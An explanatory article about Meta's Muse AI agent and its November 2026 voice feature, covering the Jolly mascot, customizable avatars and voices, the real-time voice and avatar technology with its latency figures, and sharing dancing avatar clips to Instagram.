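# Customizable avatars, the default character Jolly and Instagram sharing in Meta's Muse Voice

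## Muse and the November 2026 release

Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta, which owns Instagram. It carries out tasks as well as answering questions. For example, it can book a flight by opening a travel website, filling in the form and, after the user approves, paying for the seat. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 as a service people used by text message. On 5 November, the company began letting American users talk with it aloud while an animated figure on the screen moves its face and body along with the conversation. The default figure is a cartoon character nicknamed Jolly, but users can replace it and choose from hundreds of voices.

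### What Muse is

According to Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), people write to Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp, much as they would write to another person. The agent runs in Meta's cloud rather than on the user's phone. Meta gives each user a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) that holds the agent and the user's data and is closed to everyone else's agents. The machine has a web browser and, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*, a file system and a terminal for typed commands, so Muse can produce documents and small tools as well as visit websites. Because it runs in the cloud, Muse can keep working after the user closes the app. It contacts the user when something has changed or when it needs permission.

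Muse needs access to a user's accounts to book travel and answer email. Users choose which services to connect and how much access to give, so they can let Muse read their email but not send any. A second program, Sentinel, runs on the same machine and controls access to the internet. According to Axios's *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse proposes an action, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. Actions such as sending an email or making a purchase need the user's approval. Meta's executives told Axios that they did not want Muse to request approval for every small step, because people who get too many requests start to approve them by reflex, so lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorized go ahead without another request.

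Meta's November release added another way to reach the agent but did not change the agent, its machine or its permissions.

### From the launch to the rollout

Muse users could already customize their agent's avatar in September, before the November 2026 release. On the day Muse launched, Axios reported that users could name their agent, create an avatar for it and set how it communicates. TechRepublic also reported a setting for how proactive the agent should be. A reviewer for The Verge, an American technology site, turned Muse into a purple cat, according to AInauten's *Meta’s Muse AI works and creeps me out*, a digest of that review. The avatars did not yet have live speech or a face that moved with it.

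Meta previewed both at Connect, its annual developer event, held on 23 and 24 September at its campus in Menlo Park, California (Meta, *Save the Date*). Fried's *Mark Zuckerberg predicts Muse will become a "personal superintelligence" for billions* (2026) lists the new capabilities from the keynote on the 23rd: live video chat, real-time voice conversations with a choice of voices, and an email address for each person's agent. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the audience that voice chat would come soon, according to Newsroom America's *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026), which draws on a report by the newsletter Platformer. Zuckerberg also said that "millions" had tried Muse. A day earlier, the news site The Information had reported that more than 500,000 people used it in its first week. Both figures can be right, since Zuckerberg's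 covers the whole period up to the keynote.

*Meta prepares screen viewing and web voice calls for Muse* (Shabanov, 2026), published four days after the keynote, describes a recent build of Muse's web version. The build contained an interface styled like a phone call, which let a user speak to the agent from the browser while it kept working. Shabanov also described an early-access programme, which users joined by asking Muse to tell Meta that they wanted upcoming features. He did not list which features the programme covered, so the report does not establish that anyone outside Meta had live voice at that point.

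The release came on Thursday 5 November, when Meta published *Give Your Muse a Voice* (2026). *Meta给AI装上“脸”和“嗓子”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives the date as 6 November because it was already morning in China when Zuckerberg posted the news on Threads, Meta's text-based social network. The article also mentions clips of a dancing Muse avatar that users can share to Instagram, Facebook or WhatsApp.

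Accounts differ slightly on how widely Muse Voice was available on the first day. Gangwar (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI agent gets a voice chat mode*, quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as posting on X that "muse voice is out for everyone in the US!" Meta's own announcement uses the more cautious phrase "rolling out", which companies normally use when a feature reaches users in stages, so some Americans may well have waited longer than Wang's post suggests.

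### How a call works

To start a call, the user taps a phone icon in the top-right corner of the ordinary chat screen and begins to talk. Muse starts answering aloud in less than a second, according to a Meta figure reported by IT之家. The user can interrupt Muse while it is talking, which is more useful in speech than in text, where a reader can skip to the end of an answer.

Users can choose among three displays. A voice-only call shows no avatar, the second display places the avatar beside the chat, and the third shows it full screen for what Meta calls talking "face to face". According to Meta, whenever the avatar is visible, its lips move in time with the speech and its expressions and gestures follow the tone of the conversation. Meta says the avatar also reacts while the user is speaking so that the user can tell Muse is following along. Gangwar reports Meta's description of the moving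 face but no test of it.

Wang's post also promised that users could "video chat" with Muse. Meta describes the user seeing the avatar during a call but does not mention a camera pointed at the user. Fried's list from Connect also included "live video chat", without details. The phrase alone does not establish that Muse sees its user during a call.

Talking does not interrupt the agent's other work. Meta's main example is planning a holiday. The user starts with a half-formed idea, such as a city, the kind of place to wake up in and one meal to build the trip around, and Muse starts working on it while the user keeps talking, perhaps while walking or cooking. In the announcement, Meta also suggests rehearsing aloud for a job interview, a presentation or a pitch. An avatar that reacts to what the user says is more clearly useful in a rehearsal, because the conversation is itself the purpose.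 In the holiday example, speech is a convenient way to hand over a task, and a user who is cooking has little reason to watch a face.

Muse has to ask before it sends an email or pays for something, but Meta's November announcement does not explain how a user gives that approval on a voice-only call. Muse might accept a spoken yes, or it might require a tap on the screen after the user has read the details. The difference matters because Muse can spend money and it is easy to say yes in the flow of a conversation. Meta's executives had worried in September about users giving approvals by reflex. Users can at least check afterwards, since Muse shows them a full record of what it has done and what it plans to do.

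### Where it is available

The release covers the Muse app on mobile, the web and the Mac for users in the United States. WhatsApp is not listed, though users can send Muse written messages there. Muse is free for most uses, with subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month for people who want more. Meta does not say in its announcement that voice requires a paid plan.

Outside the United States, Muse itself was often unavailable, not only its voice feature. *Meta's Muse Gets Real-Time Voice and Expressive Avatars, Not in Canada Yet* (Blake, 2026) noted on the day of the release that Muse was not yet on the App Store in Canada. Meta wrote that it was beginning "in the US to start", which implies that other countries would follow, but it did not say which ones or when. On 6 November Gangwar still described the voice feature as available only to American users.

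Two kinds of device are to follow. The first is Meta's AI glasses, which let the wearer talk with an assistant. Meta said at the September launch that Muse was "coming soon" to the glasses, and at Connect it would say only "in the coming months", Fried reported. In November, Meta again said "coming soon", this time about voice conversations.

The other device is the Muse Charm, a handheld that Meta unveiled at Connect. Fried described it as the size of a keychain and reported that it would go on sale by December. NDTV compared it to a Tamagotchi, the virtual pet from the 1990s. Its screen shows the animated agent. Meta had not announced a price in September, but Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the plans, that it would cost about as much as a smartwatch.

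In the November announcement, Meta promises voice conversations on both devices but leaves out the avatar. This is hardly surprising for the glasses, since the range includes an audio-only model with no display. Meta's plans for the Charm are less clear, because it originally presented the device with the animated agent.

### The product names

Muse is the name of both the agent and a family of AI models that produce its answers. Meta released the first of these models, Muse Spark, in April 2026, and it powered the agent at launch. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) includes a 12 May update about faster voice responses. That update was not an early version of the November release, because it concerned the Meta AI app, a separate product, and came almost four months before the Muse agent existed.

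Muse Voice is the common name for the user-facing spoken conversation feature that began in November, and Wang used that name on X. According to Shabanov, Meta had presented the feature at Connect as "Muse Voice Mode". In the November announcement, Meta mostly called it just "voice".

Muse Voice is built on Muse Realtime Voice and Muse Realtime Avatar. According to IT之家, Muse Realtime Voice generates both what the agent says and how it says it, and Muse Realtime Avatar uses the same data stream to generate expressions, lip movements and body movements, which keeps the sound and picture in sync. Muse Voice Transcribe is a separate transcription service that Meta sells to developers for $0.18 an hour.

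The word "avatar" is the most likely source of confusion, because Meta has used it for years to mean something else, a cartoon figure of the user called a Meta Avatar. In 2023 Meta let people appear as their Meta Avatars in video calls on Messenger and Instagram. Hypebeast's *Meta Now Lets You Use an Avatar to Video Call* quotes the company calling this "a third option between camera-off and camera-on". The figure copies the caller's movements and hides their physical features. By Meta's count at the time, people had created more than a billion Meta Avatars.

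A Muse avatar represents the agent and appears at the other end of the call. The system that produces its words also generates its expressions and gestures during the conversation. By contrast, when two friends call each other on Messenger as Meta Avatars, each avatar follows the movements of the person it represents.

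## Jolly, and how users change the avatar and its voice

Jolly, the default character, appears when users first open the Muse app and guides them through what the agent can do, according to Radochia's *I tried Meta Muse for a week* (2026), a review from the phone site Android Authority. Published descriptions suggest a round, furry creature of no real species. Radochia describes a cross between a Teletubby, one of the padded, baby-faced figures from a British television programme for toddlers, and a Labubu, a furry collectible doll with pointed teeth. Sataua (2026), in *A Clippy marketing moment with Muse*, mentions fuzz and rosy cheeks. The A.V. Club's *We're aware of Meta's push to sex-meme its AI mascot*, the least friendly of the three, likens Jolly to an Ewok, a small bear-like creature from *Star Wars*, crossed with a baked bean dropped on the floor.

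### Where the name appears

The name Jolly was in use by late September. The caption of a press photograph of Connect, dated 24 September, calls Jolly the mascot for the Muse agent, and The A.V. Club used the name the next day. On the 29th, Bode (2026) wrote in *Meta's Latest AI Product Is A Terrifying And Hilarious Mess* of a cartoonish avatar that "Meta calls Jolly". According to Sataua, Meta gave Muse the character some time after the launch. If that is right, Jolly arrived within about two weeks of the launch, and the earliest users may have started with another figure or none.

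It is less clear whether Meta itself calls Jolly the default. That word comes from IT之家, and Meta mentions neither Jolly nor a default figure in its November announcement. Meta does at least use the name internally. Its *Meet Muse* (2026), which announced on 7 December that the agent had reached the European Union, opens with a picture whose file name begins "Jolly-EU". That is slight evidence, and it concerns only the name. Radochia's experience is better evidence that Jolly is the default, because the mascot appeared at the first start and Radochia had to change it to get a different one.

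Jolly is also an advertising character. In September, Meta's Alexandr Wang posted AI-generated pictures of Jolly on X, some of them sexual jokes. One showed the creature's bare backside, and another put it in bed with two men in a parody of the film *Challengers*. The A.V. Club saw the posts as an apparent attempt by Meta employees to make Muse spread online. Spotify and the software site GitHub used tamer pictures of Jolly to announce that their services now worked with Muse. Users who have replaced Jolly in the app may therefore still see it elsewhere.

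### Replacing the figure

Users can change the avatar's appearance in the settings, according to *מטא משיקה את Muse Voice עם שיחה קולית ואוואטרים מונפשים* (לנגרמן, 2026), a report from the Israeli gadget site Gadgety. IT之家 lists people, animals and other characters as possible replacements. Meta's November announcement doesn't include steps for making a new figure or a list of figures that Muse will refuse to produce.

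*What Meta Got Right With Muse* (Polat, 2026) reproduces two avatars that users had posted on Threads by early October. One is Cilantro, a green, furry Muse with glasses, which sounds more like a variation on Jolly than a replacement for it. The other is Jessica Hische's Mister Business, three fluffy creatures in a trench coat. Mister Business probably didn't come from a gallery of ready-made figures, so users could evidently give Muse their own idea, in words or as a picture, and get a matching character back.

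Cats seem to be a common choice among reviewers. The Verge's reviewer had a purple one in September, according to the caption of a screenshot that AInauten reproduced. The caption shows that users could already change the kind of animal and its colour, but not how the reviewer did so. Radochia had an orange cat named Lotus, and enjoyed watching it type at a laptop while the agent worked on a task.

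Muse often works for a while without producing anything for the user to read, and the cat at its laptop quickly shows that a job is still running. It also means that the avatar had some animation before November.

The best-known example of a customized avatar in live conversation is a video that Wang posted on X on 5 November with the news that voice was available. The avatar is a white puppy named Euler, who wears a green jacket. According to the text Gangwar reproduces, Wang wrote that he had a "sticky situation" and had asked Muse for advice, which he called "sage and calm as always".

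*能和Muse打视频电话了* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 智东西, reports that Wang used the conversation to rehearse a meeting with his boss. He asked Euler to play the boss, on the premise that he had been called in for posting too many memes on X. Wang defended himself by saying that he was using humour to promote Muse. The puppy then asked whether he had done it during working hours, and whether people might think the company endorsed some of the content. It eventually advised him to keep Muse fun but make clear that the posts were personal, add a disclaimer and stay off company time.

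The choice of subject was presumably a joke about the Jolly pictures. The video is limited evidence because a Meta executive made it to promote a Meta product and could choose which conversation to post, but it does show that avatars other than Jolly can be animated live. 智东西 describes live animation as a general feature of the avatars users build.

The video also shows that an avatar's appearance does not determine the role the agent plays. Euler looks like a puppy but questions Wang like a manager. Similarly, in Meta's own demonstration of a job interview, a Muse in a cowboy hat plays the hiring manager. The user asks Muse to take the role and, after the practice, to email the recruiter and confirm a date. The avatar then begins by asking about the user's background. In both cases, the user set the role at the start of the conversation, and the hat or the green jacket had no visible effect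 on it.

IT之家's list of possible figures includes people as well as animals, which raises the separate matter of avatars that resemble someone real.

### Choosing a voice

Users can choose from what Meta says are "hundreds" of voices, many more than most voice assistants offer. Meta's examples include one with the energy of a New Yorker and one with the flair of a pirate. Users can change the voice at any time to suit their mood. Accounts differ slightly on what Meta is counting. Gangwar writes of several hundred voice styles, and לנגרמן of hundreds of voices and speaking styles. The last description could mean either several hundred separate speakers or a few dozen recorded voices, each available in several styles.

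Voice and appearance seem to be separate choices. Meta's announcement doesn't tie the pirate voice to a pirate figure, so a user could presumably keep Jolly and have it talk like a pirate, or give the New Yorker's voice to a cat. Users will also hear the voice in places where the avatar may not appear. On voice-only calls they hear the character without seeing it, and the same will be true of AI glasses without a display. The A.V. Club also mentions a customizable voice for the Muse Charm.

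Meta's examples don't make clear whether a new voice changes only the sound or also the wording. The difference matters for a pirate voice, because people recognize a stage pirate by the vocabulary at least as much as by the accent. The voice might read out a hotel booking in ordinary English with a growl, or it might also add an "ahoy". Meta's promise of "a voice with some personality" suggests that the wording changes too. The technology would allow this, because Muse Realtime Voice produces wording and delivery together.

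The answer matters more for Muse than for a chatbot that only entertains, because a user on a call may have to catch a price, a departure time or the name of the person about to receive an email. A strong accent makes such details a little harder to follow, and playful rewording could make them harder still. Someone who likes the pirate while planning a holiday might want a plainer voice when paying for it.

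Users can change the agent's manner in other ways. They can use the communication setting that Axios reported in September, or ask Muse to play a part, as in Wang's rehearsal.

### Why the default is a cartoon creature

Meta has said little about why Jolly looks as it does, and it did not answer Sataua's questions about it. One plausible reason for the design is the uncanny valley, an idea the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori put forward in 1970. Mori proposed that people warm to a robot as it becomes more humanlike, but feel uneasy when the likeness is close and still imperfect. He thought the warmth returns only when the figure is almost indistinguishable from a healthy person. The "valley" is the dip in a graph of affinity against human likeness. Mori thought that movement made the dip deeper, so that an artificial hand that looks odd at rest becomes disturbing when it moves. He based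 the curve on his own reflections rather than measurements, and advised designers to stop at the peak before the valley, with a figure that is only moderately human and easy to like.

Jolly fits that advice well because its face can smile and talk, but nobody could mistake it for a person. A Muse avatar must also move its mouth in time with speech as the system produces it. Viewers forgive small timing errors more easily in a furry creature than in a realistic human face, where they know exactly what to expect.

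Meta may have chosen Jolly for this reason, but that is an inference. The company has met the problem elsewhere. Meta's *Foster Meaningful Connections and Interactions with Audio To Expression*, a post for developers of software for its headsets, warns that "rigid and uncanny mouth movements take away from the experience". The post concerns the older avatars that represent users, so it shows only that people at Meta knew that a poorly animated talking face can put users off.

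The uncanny valley can't fully explain why Meta chose a cuddly animal, because an abstract shape would avoid an almost-human face just as well. Meta lets users replace Jolly with a person, which is a little odd if it considered the uncanny valley a serious danger, though a company may be more careful about the figure it gives to everyone than about the ones people choose for themselves. A creature is also a convenient default because Meta does not have to choose an age, sex or ethnicity for it.

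OpenAI solved the same problem differently and explained its approach more openly. On 29 September it introduced Dots, agents for carrying out tasks, with optional colourful characters that can wear berets, bow ties or glasses. OpenAI told Sataua that its designers and some outside partners had considered abstract shapes, recognizable objects and various materials before settling on a flexible set of shapes, colours and accessories. They wanted something approachable that would not get in the way of work. The company also said that different names and appearances help people tell agents apart when several share a workspace, and that animated cues show when an agent is busy, much as Radochia's typing cat does.

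Meta's stated reasons are mostly about the agent's presence. It says the avatar's reactions show that the agent is following, and that users decide how present they want it to be. Polat also reproduces a post in which a Muse designer talks about making it feel more like an "entity" than a tool.

Polat, a product designer, admires much about that approach. Users of other AI products have to choose between models, modes and kinds of project before they can start. Muse has one main chat and a single idea to grasp, that of a personal helper with its own computer. A character is useful, in Polat's view, because it makes that idea concrete. People know how to ask a helper for something, and they do not need to know what a "cron job" (a task that a computer runs on a schedule) is. Polat adds that the branding of ChatGPT and Claude strikes most people as sterile, whereas Muse uses cuteness to build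 affection for the agent. The argument for the helper does not really depend on the cat, however, and Polat personally considers the avatar customization gimmicky and unnecessary, while conceding that a designer is hardly a typical user.

Justin Joseph, who teaches public relations at Boston University, told Sataua that it is easier to ask a friend whether they have met Dots than to explain what an AI agent is, just as people say "Roomba" rather than "autonomous robotic vacuum cleaner". He also expects a friendly character to affect how safe people think the agent is. Ed Zitron, a publicist and critic of the technology industry, told Sataua that the mascots were "entirely marketing". The two views are compatible, because a character that makes a product easy to talk about is good marketing, as Wang's pictures of Jolly show.

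### The complaint that it is childish

On 25 September, the day after the photograph of Jolly at Connect, the design site Creative Bloq published *Meta’s new AI avatar is making me feel infantilised* (Fear, 2026), which objected to a "superintelligence" taking such a cute form. The article is about the Muse agent's avatar, not the older Meta Avatars. It appeared before the avatar could hold a conversation, so the criticism concerns the avatar's appearance and the tone it sets.

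An alternative headline for the same article calls the avatar a distraction from the bigger picture. Bode makes a similar point more angrily, remarking that mass surveillance "has never been more adorable". This objection is different from finding the avatar patronizing. Changing the avatar would help someone who feels patronized by rosy cheeks but has no worries about how Meta handles data. It would not help someone who finds Jolly charming but thinks, as Bode does, that the charm draws attention away from how much the agent can see.

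Meta's stated reasons only partly answer the complaint about childishness. They explain why the agent has an animated figure that shows when it is listening, but not why the figure is cuddly, since a sober figure or a plain moving shape could do that equally well. The obvious possibility is that a cuddly figure puts nervous users at ease. Radochia, who had been slow to warm to AI, felt at ease with Muse right away and thought its friendly packaging would work for people who find the technology daunting. But Radochia was describing the whole introduction to the app, including the absence of a blank page to fill, and was also thankful that the mascot could be changed.

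Fairplay, an American group that campaigns against marketing to children, issued a statement on 30 September objecting to Meta and OpenAI using "kids mascots" for AI agents. Fear worries that the design treats adults like children, but a children's mascot might also attract children to an agent that can read email and spend money. Wang had posted sexual jokes about the same character only days earlier, which is unlikely to have helped Meta defend it.

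Customization is Meta's best reply to Fear. An adult who dislikes Jolly can replace it with something more dignified or, since November, make a voice-only call with no visible figure. But users first meet Jolly before they have had a chance to choose. Radochia had to meet Jolly first and found the orange cat afterwards. OpenAI lets people start using Dots without selecting a character.

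## How the avatar speaks and moves in real time

Meta can't prepare any avatar's movements in advance because nobody knows what the agent will say next, so the system has to produce the words, sound and picture while the user waits. At Connect, Zuckerberg said a Meta team had trained a new real-time model to animate Muse as it talks, 智东西 reports. He also talked on stage with his own Muse, Agrippa, who wears a white robe and a laurel wreath. In its November announcement, Meta calls the technologies Muse Realtime Voice and Muse Realtime Avatar and links to a research post, *Bringing Your Muse to Life*. The published performance figures come from Meta itself.

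### From the last word to the first frame

When a user on a call asks, "Is there a later flight on Friday?" and stops, the system has to decide whether the question is finished. This is hard because people also pause mid-sentence, especially when they are thinking aloud, which is what Meta recommends voice for. The crudest method is to wait for a fixed length of silence. Better methods also use wording and intonation, since "Is there a later" is plainly unfinished. Waiting longer makes the agent less likely to interrupt a user who has only paused, but it delays the reply.

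The system then has to produce a reply. The voice mode that Meta added to its Meta AI chatbot in 2024 converted the user's speech to text, wrote an answer and read it aloud, according to Tom's Guide's *I just had a conversation with Meta AI Voice*. Google's Gemini Live worked the same way at the time, while OpenAI's Advanced Voice went directly from speech to speech. A chain of separate programs loses information when one passes its output to the next. A transcript of the word "fine" doesn't show whether the speaker was pleased or annoyed, and the program that reads the answer aloud has to infer a suitable tone from the text.

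The programs in such a chain can overlap. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) describes a voice agent whose speech recognizer passes on partial transcripts while the user is still talking, and whose language model starts writing as soon as it has enough text. According to the blog, a respectable voice agent should respond within 300 milliseconds, and an avatar leaves even less room for delay because the system must also draw a face.

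Muse Realtime Voice replaces part of the chain. It generates wording and delivery together, so the same model that produces "Yes, there's one at nine" also makes the line sound cheerful or doubtful. This may be why Meta can offer so many voices. Zuckerberg said at Connect that users could describe the style they wanted and adjust the speed and accent, 智东西 reports. A model that generates the delivery can use such a description like any other instruction.

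Muse Realtime Avatar turns the voice model's output into video. The phone receives the sound and video over the internet and plays them together. The avatar is always on screen, so the "first frame" of a reply is the first image in which it starts to answer.

The agent can't answer the flight question without looking up flights, and a travel website may take several seconds to respond. A good system would say at once that it is checking and give the result later. In Meta's promotional video, which shows what the company is aiming for, a user in a kitchen talks about what to eat. Muse suggests restaurants, offers a recipe that mixes Italian and Mexican cooking, shows pasta and cheese to buy, and asks whether to invite a friend who runs a restaurant nearby. The video isn't evidence of how quickly Muse finds these things, because an advertisement can cut out the waiting.

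It is also unclear how work is divided between the voice model and the rest of the agent. In October, Meta released a family of models called Muse Wonder, which it said would improve Muse's memory across sessions and its ability to keep working on a task. Presumably the voice model keeps the conversation going and passes longer tasks to a model of that kind. If so, one model produces the immediate spoken reply while another carries out a task such as booking a flight, and their interpretations of the user's request need to match.

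### One stream for the voice and the face

Muse Realtime Voice produces speech tokens, according to 智东西, which draws on a technical post Meta published around Connect. A speech token is a code for a very short piece of speech. A model can generate these tokens one after another, much as a chatbot generates pieces of words. Meta's system uses the same tokens to produce the sound and animate the avatar.

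To animate the word "maybe", said slowly and with some doubt, the avatar model needs information about when the lips should close for the "m", how long the first vowel lasts and how unsure the speaker sounds. Speech tokens can carry all of this, whereas the written word contains none of the timing and very little of the doubt. The tokens are also available before the finished audio exists.

Meta could animate a mouth from live sound long before Muse. *Tech Note*, by Johnson, Lea and Kassis, describes Meta's Oculus Lipsync software, which analyses live or recorded speech and predicts visemes, the mouth shapes that go with particular sounds. Developers use these to move the lips of an avatar or a game character. The method works with any voice, including a human one, because it needs only the sound. With an agent, though, the voice model makes tokens, another program turns them into sound,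 and the lip-sync software then has to work out from the sound information that the tokens already contained. Feeding the tokens directly to the avatar model removes the need to analyse the sound, along with the delay and errors that come with doing so.

The difference is larger when compared with a system that animates a finished recording, which has to generate all ten seconds of a ten-second answer before it can start on the face. With a shared stream, the avatar can begin the first word while the voice model is still generating the rest of the sentence. An interruption also wastes less work, because the system has not yet produced most of the answer.

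Speakers start shaping their mouths for a sound before they make it. In "boot", for example, they round their lips for the vowel while still pronouncing the "b". An animation program can reproduce this from a finished recording because it has access to the later sounds. A live system has only what the voice model has produced so far, so it has to predict the next sound or delay the audio briefly so that the face can start moving first.

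The avatar's speech and movements must be closely synchronized. According to the International Telecommunication Union's guidance for broadcasters, viewers notice a mismatch when the sound is about 45 milliseconds early or about 125 milliseconds late. At Muse's frame rate, that is roughly one frame early or three frames late.

Even perfectly matched sound and video can go out of sync on their way to the user. A phone decodes the two separately, and a weak connection may delay the video, which takes far more data. The system therefore has to label both with the time they should play. tianpan.co suggests testing whether an avatar stays in sync over home Wi-Fi while the language model waits for a slow tool. This test is demanding but realistic, and much more informative than a successful demonstration on a powerful workstation.

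### The resolution, the frame rate and the delay

According to Meta figures reported by IT之家, the system streams vertical video of 448 by 768 pixels at 25 frames a second. The first sound and picture of a reply arrive about 870 milliseconds after the user stops talking.

Each frame contains 448 × 768 = 344,064 pixels, about a sixth as many as a frame of full high-definition video. At 25 frames a second, the system produces about 8.6 million pixels a second. Sending them uncompressed at the usual 24 bits per pixel would require about 206 megabits a second, more than a phone can reliably receive outdoors. So Meta has to compress the video, which takes a little more time.

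The number of pixels also suggests that Muse's system streams finished pictures of the avatar. A video game normally keeps a digital puppet on the player's device and moves its parts. Oculus Lipsync suits that approach because updating its 15 visemes 25 times a second takes only 375 numbers. Streaming finished pictures would explain how Muse can animate a puppy, an emperor or three creatures in a trench coat without anyone first building a jointed puppet for each.

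Many phones have screens more than 1,000 pixels wide, so a full-screen call enlarges the picture to more than twice its original width. Enlargement degrades a cartoon with large eyes and simple shapes less than a human face with fine hair and skin. 智东西 reports that Meta also embeds an invisible watermark in the generated video to trace its origin. Several early users shared screen recordings of their calls, so the watermark would be most useful if it remained detectable in them.

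At 25 frames a second, a new frame is due every 40 milliseconds. The system can spend longer than that on any one frame if it works on several at once, but it has to finish frames at that rate on average or the picture will eventually stall. It could build up a reserve of finished frames to protect against short delays, but a large reserve would make the avatar slower to react, because those frames were generated before the user's latest words.

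Other research suggests that this can be expensive. *Live Avatar* (Huang, Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) generated talking figures using a video model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It reached 20 frames a second on five H800 chips, which are data-centre processors. Five such chips for each caller would be a lot for a service that is free for most uses. Meta's modest resolution probably helps keep the cost down, and its avatar model may well be much smaller.

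The 870-millisecond delay between the end of the question and the start of the answer lasts about 22 frames, and it includes the time taken to detect that the question has ended. If the system waited for half a second of silence to detect this, it would have only 370 milliseconds, or about nine frames, left for the reply, the sound, the picture and the network. Meta's system therefore either uses a much shorter wait or starts preparing the answer before confirming that the user has finished.

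People reply faster than this: Tanya Stivers and colleagues compared answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages in 2009 and found an average gap of about 200 milliseconds. Danish had the slowest average, at just under half a second. Muse's delay is more than four times the overall average, and the extra 670 milliseconds would be about 17 frames of video. People manage such short gaps by predicting how the other person's sentence will end and planning a reply while that person is still speaking.

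A long gap before a reply can suggest reluctance. A friend who takes nearly a second to answer "Can you help me move on Saturday?" is probably about to say no. Most users will know that a delay from Muse does not mean reluctance, and they are used to some lag on video calls with people. The avatar can also help by looking thoughtful during the gap, whereas a voice-only call has only silence.

The 870-millisecond figure comes without the conditions of the measurement, so it could describe a typical call or a good one on a fast connection. It also covers only the time until a reply starts, so an agent can say "Let me check" in under a second and still take half a minute to find a flight.

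### Listening and interruptions

The avatar also has to react while the user talks. A system that strictly alternates between listening and speaking can't do this well, because it generates nothing until its turn. To make the avatar nod at the right point in a story, the system has to process the user's speech and generate new images at the same time, without speaking.

Meta had worked on this problem before. In June 2025, its researchers presented Dyadic Motion Models, along with more than 4,000 hours of recorded conversations between pairs of people. The models use the speech of both people in a conversation to generate the face and body movements of one of them, so the same model can make a figure gesture while it speaks and nod or smile while it listens. Some versions also use the other person's visible behaviour. Muse Realtime Avatar has a very similar task, but neither IT之家 nor 智东西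 mentions a connection between it and the earlier models.

The more recent *Avatar Forcing* (2026), by Ki, Jang, Jo and colleagues, animates a head that responds to the user's voice and movements, including nods and laughter, with a delay of about 500 milliseconds. In the paper's comparison, people preferred it to an earlier system more than 80% of the time. The 500-millisecond delay isn't directly comparable with Meta's 870 milliseconds, because a head can start to smile before the system has worked out what to say, but it shows that visible reactions can come much sooner than spoken answers.

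If Muse works from sound alone, its avatar can react to a laugh or a hesitant voice but not to a silent smile or a puzzled frown. A well-timed nod also doesn't prove that the agent has understood anything. A system could learn from recordings that listeners nod when a speaker slows down at the end of a phrase, and nod at the right moment even when it has misunderstood the sentence. For a user dictating an email, hearing the agent repeat the name and date is a much better check.

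Interruptions are harder to handle. Muse has to keep listening while it talks, and subtract its own voice from the microphone input so that it doesn't keep interrupting itself. It also has to distinguish an interruption such as "No, Saturday" from a cough, a passing bus or an encouraging "mm-hm", which shouldn't stop the answer. To stop, the system has to discard the queued sound and pictures and switch the avatar from talking to listening without a visible jump.

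After an interruption, the next answer has to start from what the user heard. A model can generate speech faster than anyone can listen to it, so it may have finished a ten-second answer when the user breaks in after three seconds. The system could leave out something important if it assumes the user heard all ten seconds, or repeat itself if it assumes the user heard nothing. It also has to handle stopping speech and stopping a task separately, since someone who cuts off a long explanation of hotel prices doesn't necessarily want Muse to give up the search.

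### Speed and realism in use

Early users mostly praised the timing. One, whose posts 智东西 describes, asked a red-haired cartoon Muse called Donna to explain the voice feature, then interrupted to ask which button starts it. Donna said there was no need to apologize and went on to explain. The user thought the exchange still felt natural. Another wrote that the avatar and voice stayed in sync, and that Muse did not seem to mistake background noise for the user repeating its last words.

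These are short reports by people who chose to post about a new product, and none includes a measurement. A third user recorded a call with a Muse that looked like Rem, a blue-haired anime character, but Rem appeared only as a small round portrait with a moving mouth. A portrait that small hides most gestures and many faults.

The most critical account comes from someone who had used the feature much more, talking to Muse every day, sometimes for over an hour at a time. The user reported that Muse often repeated itself after an interruption and sometimes cut in before they had finished a sentence. 智东西 published the complaint within a day of the release, so the user probably had early access, and Meta may have improved the feature since those conversations. But this account is a more useful test than a short demonstration because an hour of talk contains many more pauses and interruptions.

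Muse may repeat itself because it loses track of how much of an answer the user has heard. When it cuts in, it has probably decided too early that the user has finished speaking. Meta may have wanted to keep the delay short. Meta could make Muse wait longer, but then people who finish their sentences quickly would get slower answers. Someone who pauses to think while planning a holiday would probably prefer the longer wait.

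Jay Peters, who tried the feature for The Verge, found the replies quick but noticed occasional pauses. Meta's figure of 870 milliseconds is a typical delay, so some replies can take longer, particularly when the agent has to look something up. Peters also found the chosen avatar "a little uncanny", though users praised the synchronization. The shared stream of tokens corrects only the timing, so a face whose lips move at exactly the right time can still smile too long or look slightly past the user.

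## Dancing avatars and sharing to Instagram Stories

Users can also make a video of a Muse avatar dancing and post it on Instagram. Wang announced the feature on X on 5 November, the day of the voice release, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta's Muse AI can do TikTok dances now*. According to the article's headline, the videos go to Instagram Stories, where photos and short videos disappear after 24 hours unless the user saves them.

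### Making a clip

The user turns the avatar that already represents their agent into a dancing video and then posts it. Meta does not mention dancing in its written announcement of the same day, so it gives no list of dances, maximum length or limit on the number of clips. It is also unclear whether users can describe a dance in their own words or must pick one from a menu.

"TikTok dances" usually means short routines, set to a few seconds of a popular song, that people copy from one another on the video app TikTok. The headline may refer to well-known routines, or may just mean that the dances are short and silly. The people who create well-known routines don't always get credit. Jalaiah Harmon, a 14-year-old from the Atlanta area, created a dance called the Renegade in 2019, and millions of people had seen others perform it before most of them learned her name. Dancing avatars could also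 spread a routine without crediting its creator.

Since 2022, Instagram has played videos of up to 60 seconds as a single Story, which is long enough for a dance of this kind.

### Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp

IT之家 lists Facebook and WhatsApp as well as Instagram, and attributes the demonstration to Meta. Its Chinese sentence is missing the verb between the mention of dancing and the names of the three apps, but "share to" is the only reading that makes much sense.

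The evidence is strongest for the dancing itself, because a senior Meta executive announced it. Two news outlets say users can share the clip to Instagram, and only IT之家 names the other two destinations. Meta's written announcement confirms none of the three destinations. If users can save the clip as an ordinary video file, they can post it anywhere, including on TikTok, and the listed destinations are only the apps with a convenient button.

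When someone posts a dance to an Instagram Story, their followers see a finished video. Followers can reply to the person who posted it, but they can't use the video to give the agent a task, such as booking a table.

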